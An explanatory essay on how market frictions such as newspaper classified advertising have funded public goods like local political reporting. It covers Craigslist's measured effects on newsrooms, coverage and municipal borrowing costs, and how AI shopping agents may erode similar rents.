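# Public goods funded by market frictions that capable AI may abolish

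## How a market friction pays for a public good

Some institutions that serve the public draw their income from markets that work badly for the people who trade in them. The best-known example is the American city newspaper of about 2000, where people selling cars helped pay for reporters at city hall. In 2000, US newspapers took in $48.7 billion from print advertising, of which $19.6 billion, or 40 per cent, came from classified advertisements, short notices offering a car, a job or a flat. Car notices brought in $5.0 billion and job notices $8.7 billion, according to *Newspapers* (2011), a chapter of the US Federal Communications Commission's study of the media. Advertisers had no cheaper way to find a buyer, employee or tenant, so publishers could charge them well above cost and spend part of the surplus on the newsroom.

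AI agents, which search, compare, negotiate or buy on a person's behalf, reduce the difficulty that produces the surplus. Whether the institution then loses its income depends on how the money gets from the bad market to the newsroom, the racecourse or the charity.

### Why markets underpay for public goods

Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others and its producer can hardly exclude people who do not pay. Paul Samuelson introduced the first condition and Richard Musgrave introduced the second in 1959, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*. If Bob pays for a street lamp, for example, his neighbour Sally can walk home by its light without leaving less for him, and he can hardly stop her.

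Public knowledge of what a city council did is a good of the same kind. A publisher can lock an article behind a subscription, but the reporting also benefits people who never read it. In 1993 Bell, a working-class suburb of Los Angeles with 37,000 residents, hired Robert Rizzo to run its administration at $72,000 a year. He was earning $787,637 when the Los Angeles Times published the figure in July 2010, and prosecutors then charged eight Bell officials over the alleged theft of $5.5 million in public funds. Every taxpayer in Bell stood to gain from the reporting, including those who did not subscribe. The town's community paper had changed hands in 1998 and later closed. This one case does not prove that a surviving local paper would have caught the pay rises sooner, but Christina Garcia, a teacher and community activist, said that many residents had tried in vain to get the media's attention.

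An invented example shows why ordinary sales do not cover the cost of reporting on local government. Suppose that 40,000 residents each value having a reporter at council meetings at $5 a year. The reporter is then worth $200,000 a year to the town and costs $80,000. But residents benefit from the council's better behavior whether or not they pay, so perhaps only one in twenty does. The coverage then brings in $10,000, and a publisher who depends on those payments will not hire the reporter.

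Clay Shirky, who teaches at New York University and writes about the internet, discussed ways round this problem in a Harvard talk, transcribed in Nieman Lab's *Clay Shirky* (2009). A company can supply something the public uses if its revenue reliably exceeds its costs. Otherwise the supplier is usually an organisation funded by gifts, endowments or taxes, or a group of people who work together unpaid. Shirky thought the American newspaper a historical oddity because it was a commercial business that produced a critical public good for decades. He also doubted that charging readers would fix the finances without damaging the good, because a paywall blocks readers from forwarding stories. In 2002 the Boston Globe exposed a priest's abuse of more than 100 boys, and the story changed the conduct of a worldwide church largely because readers forwarded it to Catholics far from Boston.

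### Frictions, rents and cross-subsidies

The arrangement depended on a friction, which is anything that keeps a buyer from getting the best available deal without effort. One kind is search cost, the time, money and effort it takes to find and compare offers. A householder with a burst pipe, for example, calls the first plumber who answers instead of asking ten for a price. Another is information asymmetry, where one side of a deal knows more than the other about quality or fair price, as when a mechanic tells a driver that the brakes need replacing. A third is mispricing, where a price or a set of betting odds differs from what the available information justifies, as when a hotel keeps its festival rates after the organisers cancel the festival. A fourth is inertia, customers' habit of staying with a worse deal because switching takes attention, as when someone lets an insurance policy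 renew at a higher premium.

In economics, rent is income above what a seller would earn without the friction. If a rival offers the same insurance for $80 less and the customer never looks, the current insurer earns $80 of rent. A cross-subsidy uses the profit from one product or customer group to pay for another, as when a restaurant marks up the wine and sells the food near cost.

The economics of print gave newspaper publishers their rent. Paper is heavy and expensive to deliver (Woodcock 2024, *Saving the News*), so a publisher with more customers could spread the expense over more copies, and advertisers preferred the paper with more readers. These advantages reinforced each other until nearly every city had a single major newspaper. In 1920, 42.6 per cent of US cities had competing papers; by 2000 only 1.4 per cent did. According to *Newspapers*, newspaper advertising rates rose 253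 per cent between 1975 and 1990 while consumer prices rose 141 per cent, and the industry's cash-flow margin averaged 29 per cent by the late 1990s. That margin is a poor measure of the rent because it includes an ordinary return on presses and buildings and leaves out any rent already spent on reporters.

Shirky and Woodcock give different reasons why publishers paid for reporting. In *Newspapers and Thinking the Unthinkable* (2009), Shirky called the link between advertising and reporting "just an accident", because Wal-Mart helped to pay for the Baghdad bureau only for lack of another good vehicle for its advertisements. Woodcock sees a commercial motive. A publisher who wants every reader in a politically divided city does best with facts, since facts appeal to all sides and opinions drive some readers away. If Woodcock is right, part of the newsroom budget was the cost of gathering an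 audience to sell to advertisers, and the subsidy was smaller than it looks. Sports pages that drew enough readers to cover their own cost needed no subsidy, but coverage of dull council meetings, which few people read, probably did. On either account, the spending depended on the owner having no serious competitor.

### The funding identity

Three quantities determine how much money reaches an institution by this route:

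F = V × m × s

The money that reaches the institution is F = V × m × s, where V is the volume of trade in dollars, m is the margin that the friction allows on each dollar, and s is the share of that margin which the seller passes on. The equation is true by definition, so it predicts nothing by itself, but it helps distinguish losses from a fall in V, m or s, which look the same in the institution's accounts.

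A hypothetical newspaper sells $10 million of classified ads, earns a friction margin of 30 per cent on those sales, and spends 40 per cent of that margin on its newsroom.

| Invented case | V | m | s | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10m | 30% | 40% | $1.2m |
| Margin halves | $10m | 15% | 40% | $0.6m |
| Volume halves | $5m | 30% | 40% | $0.6m |
| Share passed on halves | $10m | 30% | 20% | $0.6m |

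The three declines have different causes, though the editor loses $600,000 each time and may well blame the same one. If the margin halves, customers have found a cheaper seller or can credibly threaten to, and a publisher who restores the old price only loses them sooner. The money has to come from a charge that every seller must collect, or from somewhere else. If the volume halves at an unchanged margin, the trade has shrunk or moved. A publisher can wait out a recession in car sales, but if the buyers and sellers have gone elsewhere, someone has to collect the money where they now deal. That is easier with a compulsory charge, such as the levy that supports British racing, than with a private surplus. If the share halves, the trade is as profitable as before but the owner is keeping more of the profit, and only a change of owner, a contract or a statute will alter that.

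American newspapers went through some of this last kind of loss before the internet took their advertising. Geneva Overholser, a former editor of the Des Moines Register, recalled that the paper's 1995 plan called for a pre-tax profit margin of 23.4 per cent, up from about 21, in a year of soaring paper prices. Her newsroom gave up another $63,000. Meanwhile Gannett, the Register's owner, had raised its quarterly earnings by 22 per cent. But such profit demands don't explain the large national fall in newsroom jobs, which came after the advertising had gone. Daily papers employed about 56,900 journalists at the peak in 1989, about 55,000 in 2006 and 41,600 in 2010.

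The three terms also affect one another. A lower margin usually means lower prices, which may increase sales. But in the invented example, sales would have to double to make up for a halved margin, and at a zero margin no volume of sales would provide any funding.

Owners can misjudge where their margin comes from. Woodcock gives the example of AT&T, the former US telephone monopoly. When the Justice Department negotiated its break-up in 1981, AT&T's managers asked to keep the long-distance business because it had long been the most profitable part. But it was profitable only because AT&T also owned the regional networks and could deny rivals the connections they needed to complete a call. After AT&T gave up those networks, many competitors entered the long-distance market, and two decades later AT&T sold itself to one of the regional companies.

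### Why a new competitor ends the subsidy

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a publisher charges $50 for a car notice that costs $20 to sell and print. The remaining $30 is split between the newsroom, which gets $12, and the owner, who gets $18. A rival then opens a website that carries only car notices and makes a profit charging $25. It can do this without being cleverer or better managed than the publisher, because it doesn't pay for reporting. If the publisher keeps the old price, the car sellers leave. If it matches the rival's price, only $5 remains above cost, so the newsroom loses more than half its money even if the owner gives up all the profit.

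Actual prices differed by much more than that. Around 2010 the Kansas City Star charged at least $419 for a job-notice package and $22.95 for a garage-sale notice, while Craigslist, the classified-advertising website, ran both for free. In his Harvard talk, which Nieman Lab transcribed, Shirky remarked that nobody with a good idea for a jobs site would launch it to give the profits to a newsroom. Each advertiser who left saved money and did nothing wrong. The loss was spread thinly across the town's residents, and no single advertiser had reason to consider it.

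A voluntary cross-subsidy lasts as long as the people who overpay have no better alternative. *Cross-Subsidies* (Brooks, Galle and Maher, 2018) defines a cross-subsidy as a pool in which some members pay more than they would outside it so that others can pay less. Unless a market failure or a regulation holds the pool together, those who overpay will presumably leave and the subsidy will quickly vanish. Compulsion can keep them in the pool, and so can the lack of a better option. Before 2010, no US law required employers to offer health insurance, yet most did, and healthy workers stayed in plans that charged them for their less healthy colleagues because insurance bought alone was worse.

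### A hidden tax, or the subsidy that is available

If the car seller's extra $30 pays for something the whole town uses, it looks a lot like a tax. Richard Posner's *Taxation by Regulation* (1971) is the classic statement of this idea. Posner wanted to explain why regulated companies kept providing loss-making services, sometimes indefinitely, out of the profits from other services. Neither of the usual theories, that regulators imitate competition or that they shelter companies from it, explained the practice. He proposed that regulation is also a way of taxing.

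Advocates of replacing such subsidies with open funding have since argued from economic theory, and Brooks and colleagues set out their case before answering it. Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 that, under certain assumptions, a tax on some purchases and not others is never better than an income tax and usually worse, because it discourages work just as much and also distorts what people buy. A narrow tax also does more damage than a broad one that raises the same amount, because the harm grows faster than the rate. Collecting $100 from one person distorts behaviour twice as much as collecting $50 from each of two. With open budgets, officials also have to show what they spend and raise the money for it.

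Another objection to friction-based funding concerns who pays. Customers who compare prices avoid the charge, so it falls on those who know least, have the least time or trust the seller most. Few people would support a tax on not shopping around if a government proposed it openly.

Posner did not think it obvious that higher income tax rates would pay for the same services more efficiently, though he was writing five years before Atkinson and Stiglitz. Defenders of hidden subsidies also argue that these subsidies should be compared with the public funding that legislators would actually approve and keep approving. Brooks and colleagues observe that programmes needing a fresh appropriation from the US Congress every year are easy to raid, since cutting one frees money for another. Subsidies that run through private prices stay off the budget, so they can't be raided in this way, and they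 are harder to repeal. They may also distort behaviour less if people notice them less, but Brooks and colleagues treat that as an open empirical question, and they concede that mistaken subsidies would be harder to repeal too.

The argument that hidden funding lasts longer is strong for a statutory levy but weak for a private surplus. Its examples are mostly subsidies that law creates or sustains, and these last because the law is hard to change. The newspaper's subsidy came from a private surplus. It needed no votes to begin, had no legal protection when competitors arrived, and could end without a legislature repealing it.

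Independence is a better argument for subsidizing news through advertising. Shirky told a Harvard audience that when Ford hinted it might withdraw its advertising over coverage of vehicle rollovers, the New York Times answered "Okay". Ford had few other places to advertise, so it could not dictate the news. Political money can make the press less independent. In 1830, 22 editors in New York State held jobs as postmasters, and 59 journalists received government appointments under President Andrew Jackson. But public support need not depend on favours. From the early republic, the government also carried newspapers by post far below cost, a general discount that helped publishers reach readers beyond their home towns.

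### Public goods and valued institutions

Horse racing is the main example of a different category, valued institutions, which many people want to keep whether or not their output is a public good. Racing is not a public good in the strict sense, because a racecourse can turn away anyone without a ticket.

People who seldom or never use an institution can have an economic reason to want it kept. Weisbrod (1964), in *Collective-consumption services of individual-consumption goods*, used the examples of national parks, hospitals and urban transit. Each sells its services to individuals, but people who are not using a hospital today still value being able to use it later, and user fees do not capture that value. The argument is strongest where use is rare and uncertain and where a service is costly or impossible to restart once it stops. A racecourse, for example, would be very hard to reopen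 after a developer had built houses on it. Affection for the sport is not enough to show how many non-visitors would pay anything to keep the option of going, which is an empirical question.

The loss of a subsidy does not show that anyone should replace it. People selling cars can now advertise for free, and a complete account has to weigh their savings against the loss of reporting on, for example, council meetings. It also has to distinguish the service from the organisation that used to supply it. Shirky wrote that "Society doesn't need newspapers" but does need journalism, and he thought that many small experiments might supply it in ways the old publishers could not.

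## Classified advertising and the local newspaper

### Why three lines cost so much

In 1995 an employer looking for a secretary could put a card in the window, pay an agency or advertise in the newspaper. The newspaper reached most of the city's job seekers, while a card reached people walking past, so the publisher could charge a high price. Newspapers charged hundreds of dollars for three lines of agate, the tiny type of the listings pages, according to Newsosaur's *Digital nabs 77% of classified sales, says study* (2014), a post on a blog about the newspaper business.

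Publishers set the price of a notice by what it was worth to the person placing it. The Kansas City Star charged about eighteen times as much for its job-notice package as for its garage-sale notice. The package may have bought more space or more days, but it can hardly have cost eighteen times as much to print. A vacancy costs an employer money every week, while a garage sale might bring in less than $200.

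They could do this because nobody undercut them. Most had no rival paper in their city, and a newcomer selling only listings would have had to attract buyers and sellers at the same time, since neither group would come without the other. Established papers already had readers who came for the football scores, the weather and the comics, and showing them a car notice cost almost nothing extra. Searching the columns for a flat with a pen was slow, but readers had no other place that listed so many of the city's vacant flats.

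### The fall in revenue after 2000

US newspapers' revenue from classifieds peaked in 2000 at $19.6 billion, about a third of their total revenue, which included roughly $11 billion that readers paid for their papers. The average paper got slightly less of its revenue from classifieds, around 30 per cent, according to Butts (2025) in *The Surprising Link Between Craigslist, Classified Ads, and Political Polarization*. Larger papers probably relied on classifieds more, which would account for the gap. Classifieds historically supplied an even larger share of profits, over 40 per cent (Newsosaur, 2008).

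| Year | Classified revenue, US newspapers | Change since 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $19.6bn | |
| 2007 | $14.2bn | −28% |
| 2009 | $6.2bn | −68% |
| 2013 | $4.1bn | −79% |

Newspapers' annual classified sales fell by $5.4 billion between 2000 and 2007, and by another $8 billion between 2007 and 2009. MediaPost's *2000-2010: The Decade That Killed (Newspaper) Classifieds* put the second drop at 56 per cent. By 2013 total advertising revenue was much smaller, and classifieds supplied less than 18 per cent of it, down from 40 per cent.

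Revenue from job notices fell furthest, from $2.14 billion in the third quarter of 2000 to $185 million in the third quarter of 2010. Between 2000 and 2009, revenue from car notices fell 74 per cent and from property notices 56 per cent, according to Poynter (2010), the journalism institute. The remaining notices earned nearly as much in 2009 as in 2000, largely because paid obituaries had become almost universal. Families place obituaries to tell the town about a death, not to help anyone find a better deal, and the newspaper still had the town's readers, so a searchable website offered little advantage. Garage-sale notices held up too, perhaps because they had never cost much.

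The recession makes it harder to judge Craigslist's effect from the timing of the decline. Quarterly revenue from property notices peaked at $1.35 billion in 2006, when Craigslist already served well over a hundred places, and collapsed when the housing market did. During the slump, Columbia Journalism Review published a defence of Craigslist that blamed the economy. Rick Edmonds, Poynter's media business analyst, expected some of the job advertising to return in 2010 and 2011, but the classified total kept falling. Meanwhile, the share of internet users who had ever visited an online classified site rose from 22 per cent in 2005 to 49 per cent a few years later, according to Pew Research Center. Employers who stopped advertising in the recession apparently found other ways to recruit when they began hiring again.

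### How Craigslist changed newspaper prices

Economists can measure part of this loss because Craigslist spread slowly, so for most of the 2000s some publishers faced a free competitor for classifieds while others in similar towns did not. Craigslist began in San Francisco in 1995 and served only the Bay Area until 2000. It then opened sites in big cities such as Boston, New York and Chicago, and covered 115 places by 2005 and 331 by 2008, according to a 2021 draft of Djourelova, Durante and Martin's *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers*.

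*Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets* (2014), by Robert Seamans of New York University and Feng Zhu of Harvard Business School, covers the years 2000 to 2007 and uses difference-in-differences, a method that compares changes instead of levels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after Craigslist arrives, the price of a classified notice falls from $100 to $70 at papers that rely heavily on classifieds and from $100 to $90 at papers that rely on them less. The researchers treat the $10 fall as what would have happened to both groups, and the other $20 as the extra damage to the reliant papers. They classed a paper as reliant if its staff included a manager for classified advertising.

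Classified rates at those papers fell by 20.7 per cent, according to NYU Stern's *New Research Looks at Craigslist’s Damaging Blow to Local Newspapers*. Subscription prices rose by 3.3 per cent, circulation fell by 4.4 per cent, and rates for display advertisements, the larger ones that shops and brands buy, fell by 3.1 per cent.

These changes occur because a publisher sells to both readers and advertisers. It normally keeps subscriptions cheap because each extra reader raises what advertisers will pay. When classifieds earn less, an extra reader is worth less, so the publisher has less reason to keep subscriptions cheap. Some readers leave as the price rises, and display advertisers pay less for the smaller audience. In *Technology Shocks in Multi-Sided Markets*, an earlier version of the study, Seamans and Zhu set out to test the prediction that competition on one side of such a market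 can raise prices on another.

The higher subscription price did not make up for lost sales, since a 3.3 per cent rise on 4.4 per cent fewer copies leaves subscription income about 1 per cent lower. The price rise is also open to doubt, because Djourelova and colleagues found no significant effect on subscription prices in their 2021 draft. Both studies found that readership fell.

Seamans and Zhu estimated that Craigslist saved buyers of classified ads $5 billion over the eight years from 2000 to 2007, or about $625 million a year. The Week's *Craigslist took nearly $1 billion a year away from dying newspapers* overstates this.

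### Fewer political editors and less political news

Seamans and Zhu studied prices and circulation. In *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers*, Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2025) studied what publishers cut when they lost classified revenue, and how voters were affected. Like Seamans and Zhu, they used Craigslist's county-by-county arrival between 1995 and 2009 and compared papers that relied more on classifieds with papers that relied less on them.

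Their main source was a set of industry yearbooks that list the staff of more than 1,500 daily papers by name and job title, so they could count political editors separately from other staff, such as sports editors. They dated Craigslist's arrival from its own list of openings or from the first copy of each local site in the Internet Archive. They assigned each paper to the county of its head office, which is reasonable because the median paper had about 85 per cent of its subscribers there. Like Seamans and Zhu, they treated papers with a classified manager as reliant on classifieds. They checked this measure on 262 papers and found that those with such a manager gave about 35 per cent more pages to classifieds than otherwise similar papers without one.

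After Craigslist arrived, papers that relied on classifieds cut both managers and newsroom staff, including editors who covered politics. Gregory Martin, one of the three economists, told Butts that the local politics desk was cut first, while sports and entertainment writers were more or less unaffected. Local political reporting cost more to produce than sports or entertainment and drew fewer readers. If a publisher's surplus had been paying for only some pages, one would expect these cuts when it disappeared.

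The papers then printed less about politics. Butts reports that mentions of candidates in local congressional races fell by an average of 12 per cent. The 2021 draft put the fall in coverage of local members of Congress at about 30 per cent. The two measures differ somewhat, but the gap between the estimates is wide enough that the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

Readership fell as well, especially among people with a strong interest in politics. Some subscribers were evidently paying for political news and left when there was less of it, which suggests that publishers did not provide it purely as charity. Publishers may have cut more than was in their interest, or they may have judged, perhaps correctly, that the lost subscribers were worth less than the reporters' salaries. The people who stopped reading do not seem to have gone elsewhere for news, as Djourelova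 and colleagues found no offsetting rise in news consumption online, on television or radio, or in national papers in the 2021 draft.

In places where people saw less local political news, more voters chose the same party for every office, and more ideologically extreme candidates entered congressional races and did well in them. Coverage fell most before primary elections, when voters most need it. Candidates in a primary belong to the same party, so the party label doesn't help voters tell a moderate from an extremist. Martin's explanation is that extreme candidates normally lose votes when people know how extreme they are.

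Djourelova and colleagues call this last link an association, which is more cautious wording than they use for staff and coverage. The caution is sensible because congressional districts seldom match a newspaper's home county, and many other things changed American politics in those years. Local papers also seem to have affected which candidates people chose more than whether they voted, at least in the 2021 draft, which reports no significant effect on turnout.

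### Whether newspapers were declining anyway

According to a Nieman Lab chart that runs to 2008, newspapers' share of all advertising peaked at close to 50 per cent in 1933 and fell steadily from 1949, long before Craigslist. But their advertising revenue kept growing until 2000 because the whole market was growing, so publishers could keep paying reporters.

Another rival explanation is that people read classifieds for their own sake. *Craigslist and the destruction of newspapers*, an industry veteran's essay, describes the listings of the 1960s and 1970s as both useful and entertaining, and argues that Craigslist did more damage through lost readers than lost revenue. If so, people would have dropped the paper because the listings had gone, regardless of any changes to its political coverage. Djourelova and colleagues tested this in their 2021 draft and found that the readers who left were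 those likely to care about the news pages, and that people with a special interest in classifieds were no more likely to leave than anyone else. This counts against the essay's account for the 2000s, but has no bearing on earlier decades.

Craigslist spread gradually, which helps separate its effect on newspapers from other causes of their decline. A recession, or Google's growth in display advertising, hits newspapers in Boston and in a small Kansas town in the same year, whether or not Craigslist has reached them. Comparing the two places at each date removes the effects of these shared shocks, and comparing each paper with its own past removes lasting differences between places, such as a rich suburb and a poor one. Broadband is harder to rule out because it also reached towns at different times. Djourelova and colleagues therefore controlled for the quality of local internet service.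 They also found that, after accounting for internet quality and population, the date of Craigslist's arrival was unrelated to the characteristics of local newspapers.

Most local Craigslist sites made no profit, and the founder, Craig Newmark, showed little interest in changing that. This makes the site's effect on newspapers easier to measure. A company seeking the most profit might have gone first to towns where the newspaper was already weak, and the researchers would then have mistaken that weakness for the effect of competition.

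The comparison would still attribute all the damage to Craigslist if a specialist car or property site became popular in the same towns at the same time and hurt the same classified-reliant papers. The two studies are not independent evidence on this point, because both use the same sequence of openings and the same indicator of reliance. A hidden fault in the sequence or the indicator would affect both studies.

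The method also cannot measure how much of the national decline Craigslist caused, because it removes whatever affected every town at once, including the effect of national competitors such as the jobs site Monster. Craigslist's part appears to have been modest. Newspapers sold $5.4 billion less in classifieds in 2007 than in 2000, which is more than Seamans and Zhu's estimate of everything advertisers saved through Craigslist in the whole eight years. Peter Zollman, whose consultancy AIM Group has followed the classified business for decades, called the claim that Craigslist killed newspapers "a gross canard" in a 2019 analysis quoted in Slashdot's *Did Craigslist Really Kill the Newspaper Industry?*.

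Zollman is probably right about Craigslist, but his point does little to weaken the larger case, because Monster, the car sites and the property sites all removed the same friction. Craigslist's arrival just left the clearest record.

### What taxpayers lose when a paper closes

The loss of political coverage is hard to put in dollars, but local governments' borrowing costs offer an indirect measure. Cities, counties and school districts borrow by selling bonds, and lenders demand a higher yield, the annual return on the bond, when they have less confidence in the borrower. Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020), in *Financing dies in darkness?*, examined how those yields changed in 204 US counties that lost a daily newspaper between 1996 and 2015.

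Beginning three years after a newspaper's closure, yields on newly issued bonds were 5.5 basis points (0.055 percentage points) higher than they would otherwise have been. The rise was 10.6 basis points for revenue bonds, which the borrower repays from a particular project's income and which offer more scope for misuse. Gao and colleagues put the cost at $650,000 for an average bond issue, multiplying $65 million by ten basis points and ten years. Ten basis points is at the upper end of their range, and using 5.5 instead gives about $360,000.

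Economic decline could both close a town's newspaper and weaken its credit. To account for this, "Financing Dies in Darkness?" compares each county that lost its newspaper with a neighbouring county of similar population that kept its own. Municipal bond yields rose by 7.3 basis points more where the newspaper had closed. The study found no significant effect in counties with several newspapers, where others remained to watch the council after one closed. Both results are hard to explain by a poor local economy.

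A third test uses the arrival of Craigslist, which raised the chance of a closure by about ten percentage points. Closures that followed from it raised yields by four to six basis points. The effect on closures seems at odds with Djourelova and colleagues' 2021 draft, which found no significant effect on the number of papers. Part of the difference may come from definitions, because Gao and colleagues counted the many dailies that cut back to fewer than four issues a week as closures. The test also assumes that Craigslist affected borrowing costs only by closing papers. That is probably not quite true, since coverage also thinned at papers that stayed open. Some of the rise in yields may come from this thinner reporting, though the distinction makes little difference to taxpayers.

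After a local newspaper closed, the number of government employees rose by about four for every 1,000 residents, tax revenue by about $85 a head and the deficit by about $53 a head. This fits the idea that officials spend more freely when nobody reports on them, although some of the extra money presumably paid for services that residents wanted. The internet did not make up for the lost newspapers, since closures affected municipal bond yields about as much in states with high internet use as in states with low use. The data end in 2015, before many of today's non-profit news sites had grown, so they are weak evidence about what such sites can do now.

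A 2024 study by Matherly and Greenwood found that federal corruption cases increased after a major daily closed and that digital-only outlets did not have the same deterrent effect, according to Rebuild Local News' *Local News Shortage Leads to $1.1 Billion in Extra Borrowing Costs*. Rebuild Local News campaigns for public support of local journalism, and Dermot Murphy, of the bond study, co-wrote its 2026 analysis. The $1.1 billion a year comes from applying an average premium of 8.6 basis points to the outstanding bonds of every area without a paper.

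That total is less reliable than the original study's findings. The analysis counts about 2,000 counties as having no paper, but Gao and colleagues excluded the 1,863 counties that had no daily between 1996 and 2015 because they tend to be small and sparsely populated. Most of the counties in the total therefore never experienced the kind of closure the study measured. The estimate also assumes that borrowing is proportional to population within each state, and it uses a map of newspapers that is about ten years old.

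### Who kept the money

The proven cost to public borrowers looks smaller than the advertisers' saving of about $625 million a year. The bonds that Gao and colleagues examined in the counties that lost a paper totaled about $432 billion. If all of them had carried the extra 5.5 basis points, the cost would have been about $240 million a year. That figure almost certainly overstates the cost Craigslist caused, because many of the bonds were issued before the local paper closed and Craigslist caused only some of the closures.

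The extra taxes could reverse the comparison. At $85 a head, a county of 77,000 people, about the median among those that lost a paper, pays $6.5 million more a year. If all of that were waste, about a hundred such counties would cancel the whole saving, but nobody knows what fraction was waste. The calculation also omits the value of political coverage lost at papers that survived, and what people gained from listing things on Craigslist that they would never have paid a newspaper to advertise.

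Even if advertisers saved more than newspapers lost, newspapers did not receive the savings. A report by Bob Cauthorn, a former digital executive at the San Francisco Chronicle's website, valued an average job notice in a big-city daily at $700, while Craigslist charged $75, according to ClickZ's *Study: Craigslist Costs Bay Area Newspapers $50M/Year*. When an employer switched, the publisher lost $700, Craigslist gained $75 and the employer kept $625. The employer could spend that on wages or lower prices and had no reason to give any of it to a newsroom.

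Craigslist earned too little to replace the lost subsidy. Newsosaur, citing an AIM Group estimate, put Craigslist's 2014 revenue at $335 million, with about 40 employees and a pre-tax profit margin above 80 per cent. That revenue was less than 2 per cent of what newspapers had taken in from classifieds in 2000. Newmark has since given $20 million, or 0.4 per cent of the $5 billion that advertisers saved, to the journalism school of the City University of New York.

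Not all the money was saved, however. Sites for jobs, cars and homes still charged the people who gained most from a listing. AIM Group estimated total US classified revenue at $31.6 billion in 2014, more than newspapers earned from classifieds at their peak, though the estimate includes Airbnb's commissions and the comparison is not adjusted for inflation. In the funding identity, much of V and some of m survived the move online, but s fell to zero because the new owners had no newsroom.

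Publishers could have been among those owners. In the 1990s the Boston Globe turned down a chance to invest in Monster because its managers did not want cheap online notices to take revenue from their print recruitment ads. Zollman argues that well-run newspaper companies in Scandinavia and elsewhere adapted and prospered. Those examples suggest that American publishers lost more than they had to, but they do not show that an American owner with a profitable jobs site would have kept the politics desk, since nothing would have obliged the owner to spend the profit on it.

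## What AI agents do to search costs

Craigslist made it easy to find a buyer for a used car. AI agents could make searching as easy for almost any purchase, which would put many more sellers in the newspaper publisher's position. How far their prices would fall depends on how search costs keep prices high.

### Why a small search cost can keep prices high

George Stigler's "The Economics of Information" (1961) starts from the fact that searching for a low price takes a buyer's time. A sensible buyer keeps asking for quotations until the time needed for the next one is worth more than the money it is likely to save. Suppose shops charge between $100 and $200 for the same washing machine, and every price in that range is equally common. One quotation averages $150, the lower of two averages $133, the lowest of three $125 and the lowest of four $120. If each quotation takes $6 worth of time,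 the third is worth getting because it saves about $8, but the fourth is not because it saves only $5. The buyer stops at three, so a shop charging $160 still sells to people whose other two quotations were higher.

If a quotation costs 10 cents, an agent following the same rule should collect 31, and the lowest will average about $103. The shop charging $160 then sells almost nothing.

Peter Diamond reached a gloomier result in 1971 by letting sellers exploit buyers' reluctance to search. Suppose the machine costs $100 to supply, nobody will pay more than $200 for it, and the first quotation is free but each further one costs $6. If every shop charges $120, any one can ask $125, because a customer would spend $6 to save $5 by going elsewhere. Once they all charge $125, they can all move to $130, and so on up to $200, the price a monopolist would choose. A shop that cuts its price gains nothing,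 since nobody hears of the cut without paying for another quotation. Lowering the search cost to 10 cents makes the steps smaller, but the price still climbs to $200.

This trap requires every buyer to face some search cost, so it breaks if even a few people have agents that see all the prices at once. Suppose 20 shops split 2,000 buyers evenly and charge $200, of which $100 is profit. Each shop earns $10,000 from its 100 customers. Then 200 of the buyers get agents, while the rest still buy from the first shop they try. A shop that cuts its price to $195 wins all 200 agent users on top of its 90 other customers, and earns $27,550. Its rivals cut their prices too, but none goes below about $131, because selling to all 290 customers at that price earns no more than the $9,000 a shop can make by charging $200 to just the 90 who don't compare prices.

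In the standard solution to this kind of problem, shops keep varying their prices and each earns $9,000 on average. A tenth of the buyers have agents, so the shops lose a tenth of their rent, and they would lose half if half the buyers had agents. An institution funded by a share of that rent would lose income steadily as agents spread, with no sudden drop to warn its managers.

The figure that matters is therefore the share of shoppers who delegate their choices, which sales totals do not measure. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) cites an Adobe announcement that online holiday spending reached a record $257.8 billion, "with consumers embracing generative AI tools". That total covers every online purchase, with or without AI. A shopper who asks a chatbot for gift ideas but compares prices and pays without its help belongs with the 1,800 buyers in the example, not the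 200.

### Negotiation, contracts and congestion

Searching is only one of the costs of using a market. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that the costs of learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that people keep to them explain much of how firms are organised. *The Coasean Singularity* (2025), by Shahidi, Rusak and three other economists, argues that AI agents could do all of these tasks at very low cost. One of the five, Andrey Fradkin, works for Amazon, which has a large stake in the question.

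Agents are expected to catch on first where people already hire a human go-between or use a matching website, as they do for houses, jobs and insurance. Landlords know that a prospective tenant wants the haggling to end. An agent could bargain with dozens of landlords at once, and could start in January 2026 for a lease in the summer of 2027. Agents should also reduce the profit that firms make from customers' mistakes. For example, many people choose phone contracts that don't suit their usage, and an agent with their past bills could pick better ones.

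Many economists made a similar forecast about the internet, expecting it to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely failed to. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that human search costs stayed high because people's time became more valuable as they became more productive. That obstacle should not apply to software, but two others might. When products differ, lower search costs can raise prices, because buyers find the one that suits them best and care less about its price. Firms can also make their prices harder to compare, and capable agents give them more reason to do so.

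*The Coasean Singularity* also describes congestion, where making a task easier for one person makes things harder for others. If an agent can write a tailored job application with almost no effort, applicants will send far more of them, and employers will spend more time sorting them and may choose worse candidates. A small application fee would reduce the number of applications by restoring some of the friction.

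Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, worry more about what agents will choose. Nobody can state all their preferences in advance, so an agent will sometimes buy the wrong thing. If these mistakes are independent and average out, market prices barely change. But if millions of people use agents that all lean towards the same marketplace, prices stop reflecting what people want, and the marketplace gains power over its sellers. In repeated pricing games, sellers' algorithms have also learned to hold prices above the competitive level without any agreement between their owners. Hadfield and Koh cite real-world evidence from German petrol stations, which adopted algorithmic pricing in 2017.

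Bargaining could also go wrong, because people who can choose their agent's character will want one that isn't desperate for a deal. If both sides choose stubborn agents, some deals that would have benefited both will fall through.

Whether buyers gain from AI agents may depend on whether the agents make each check of a seller easier or more thorough. In *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets*, Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues (2026) model customers who learn from earlier customers' experiences, as when people choose a caterer. They prove that lowering the cost of each check, without changing how much it uncovers, leaves buyers better off in the long run. More thorough checks can leave them worse off, partly because price competition weakens. For example, if an agent finds that only one caterer can serve a gluten-free dinner on Saturday, the customer avoids a bad match, but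 that caterer no longer has to compete on price.

Thorough checks can also mislead later customers if the website records that a caterer failed but not why. A caterer who was busy that day then looks the same as one who can't cook the dish, and people may stop considering a good business. Recording the result of each check can solve this problem.

### What happened when agents went shopping

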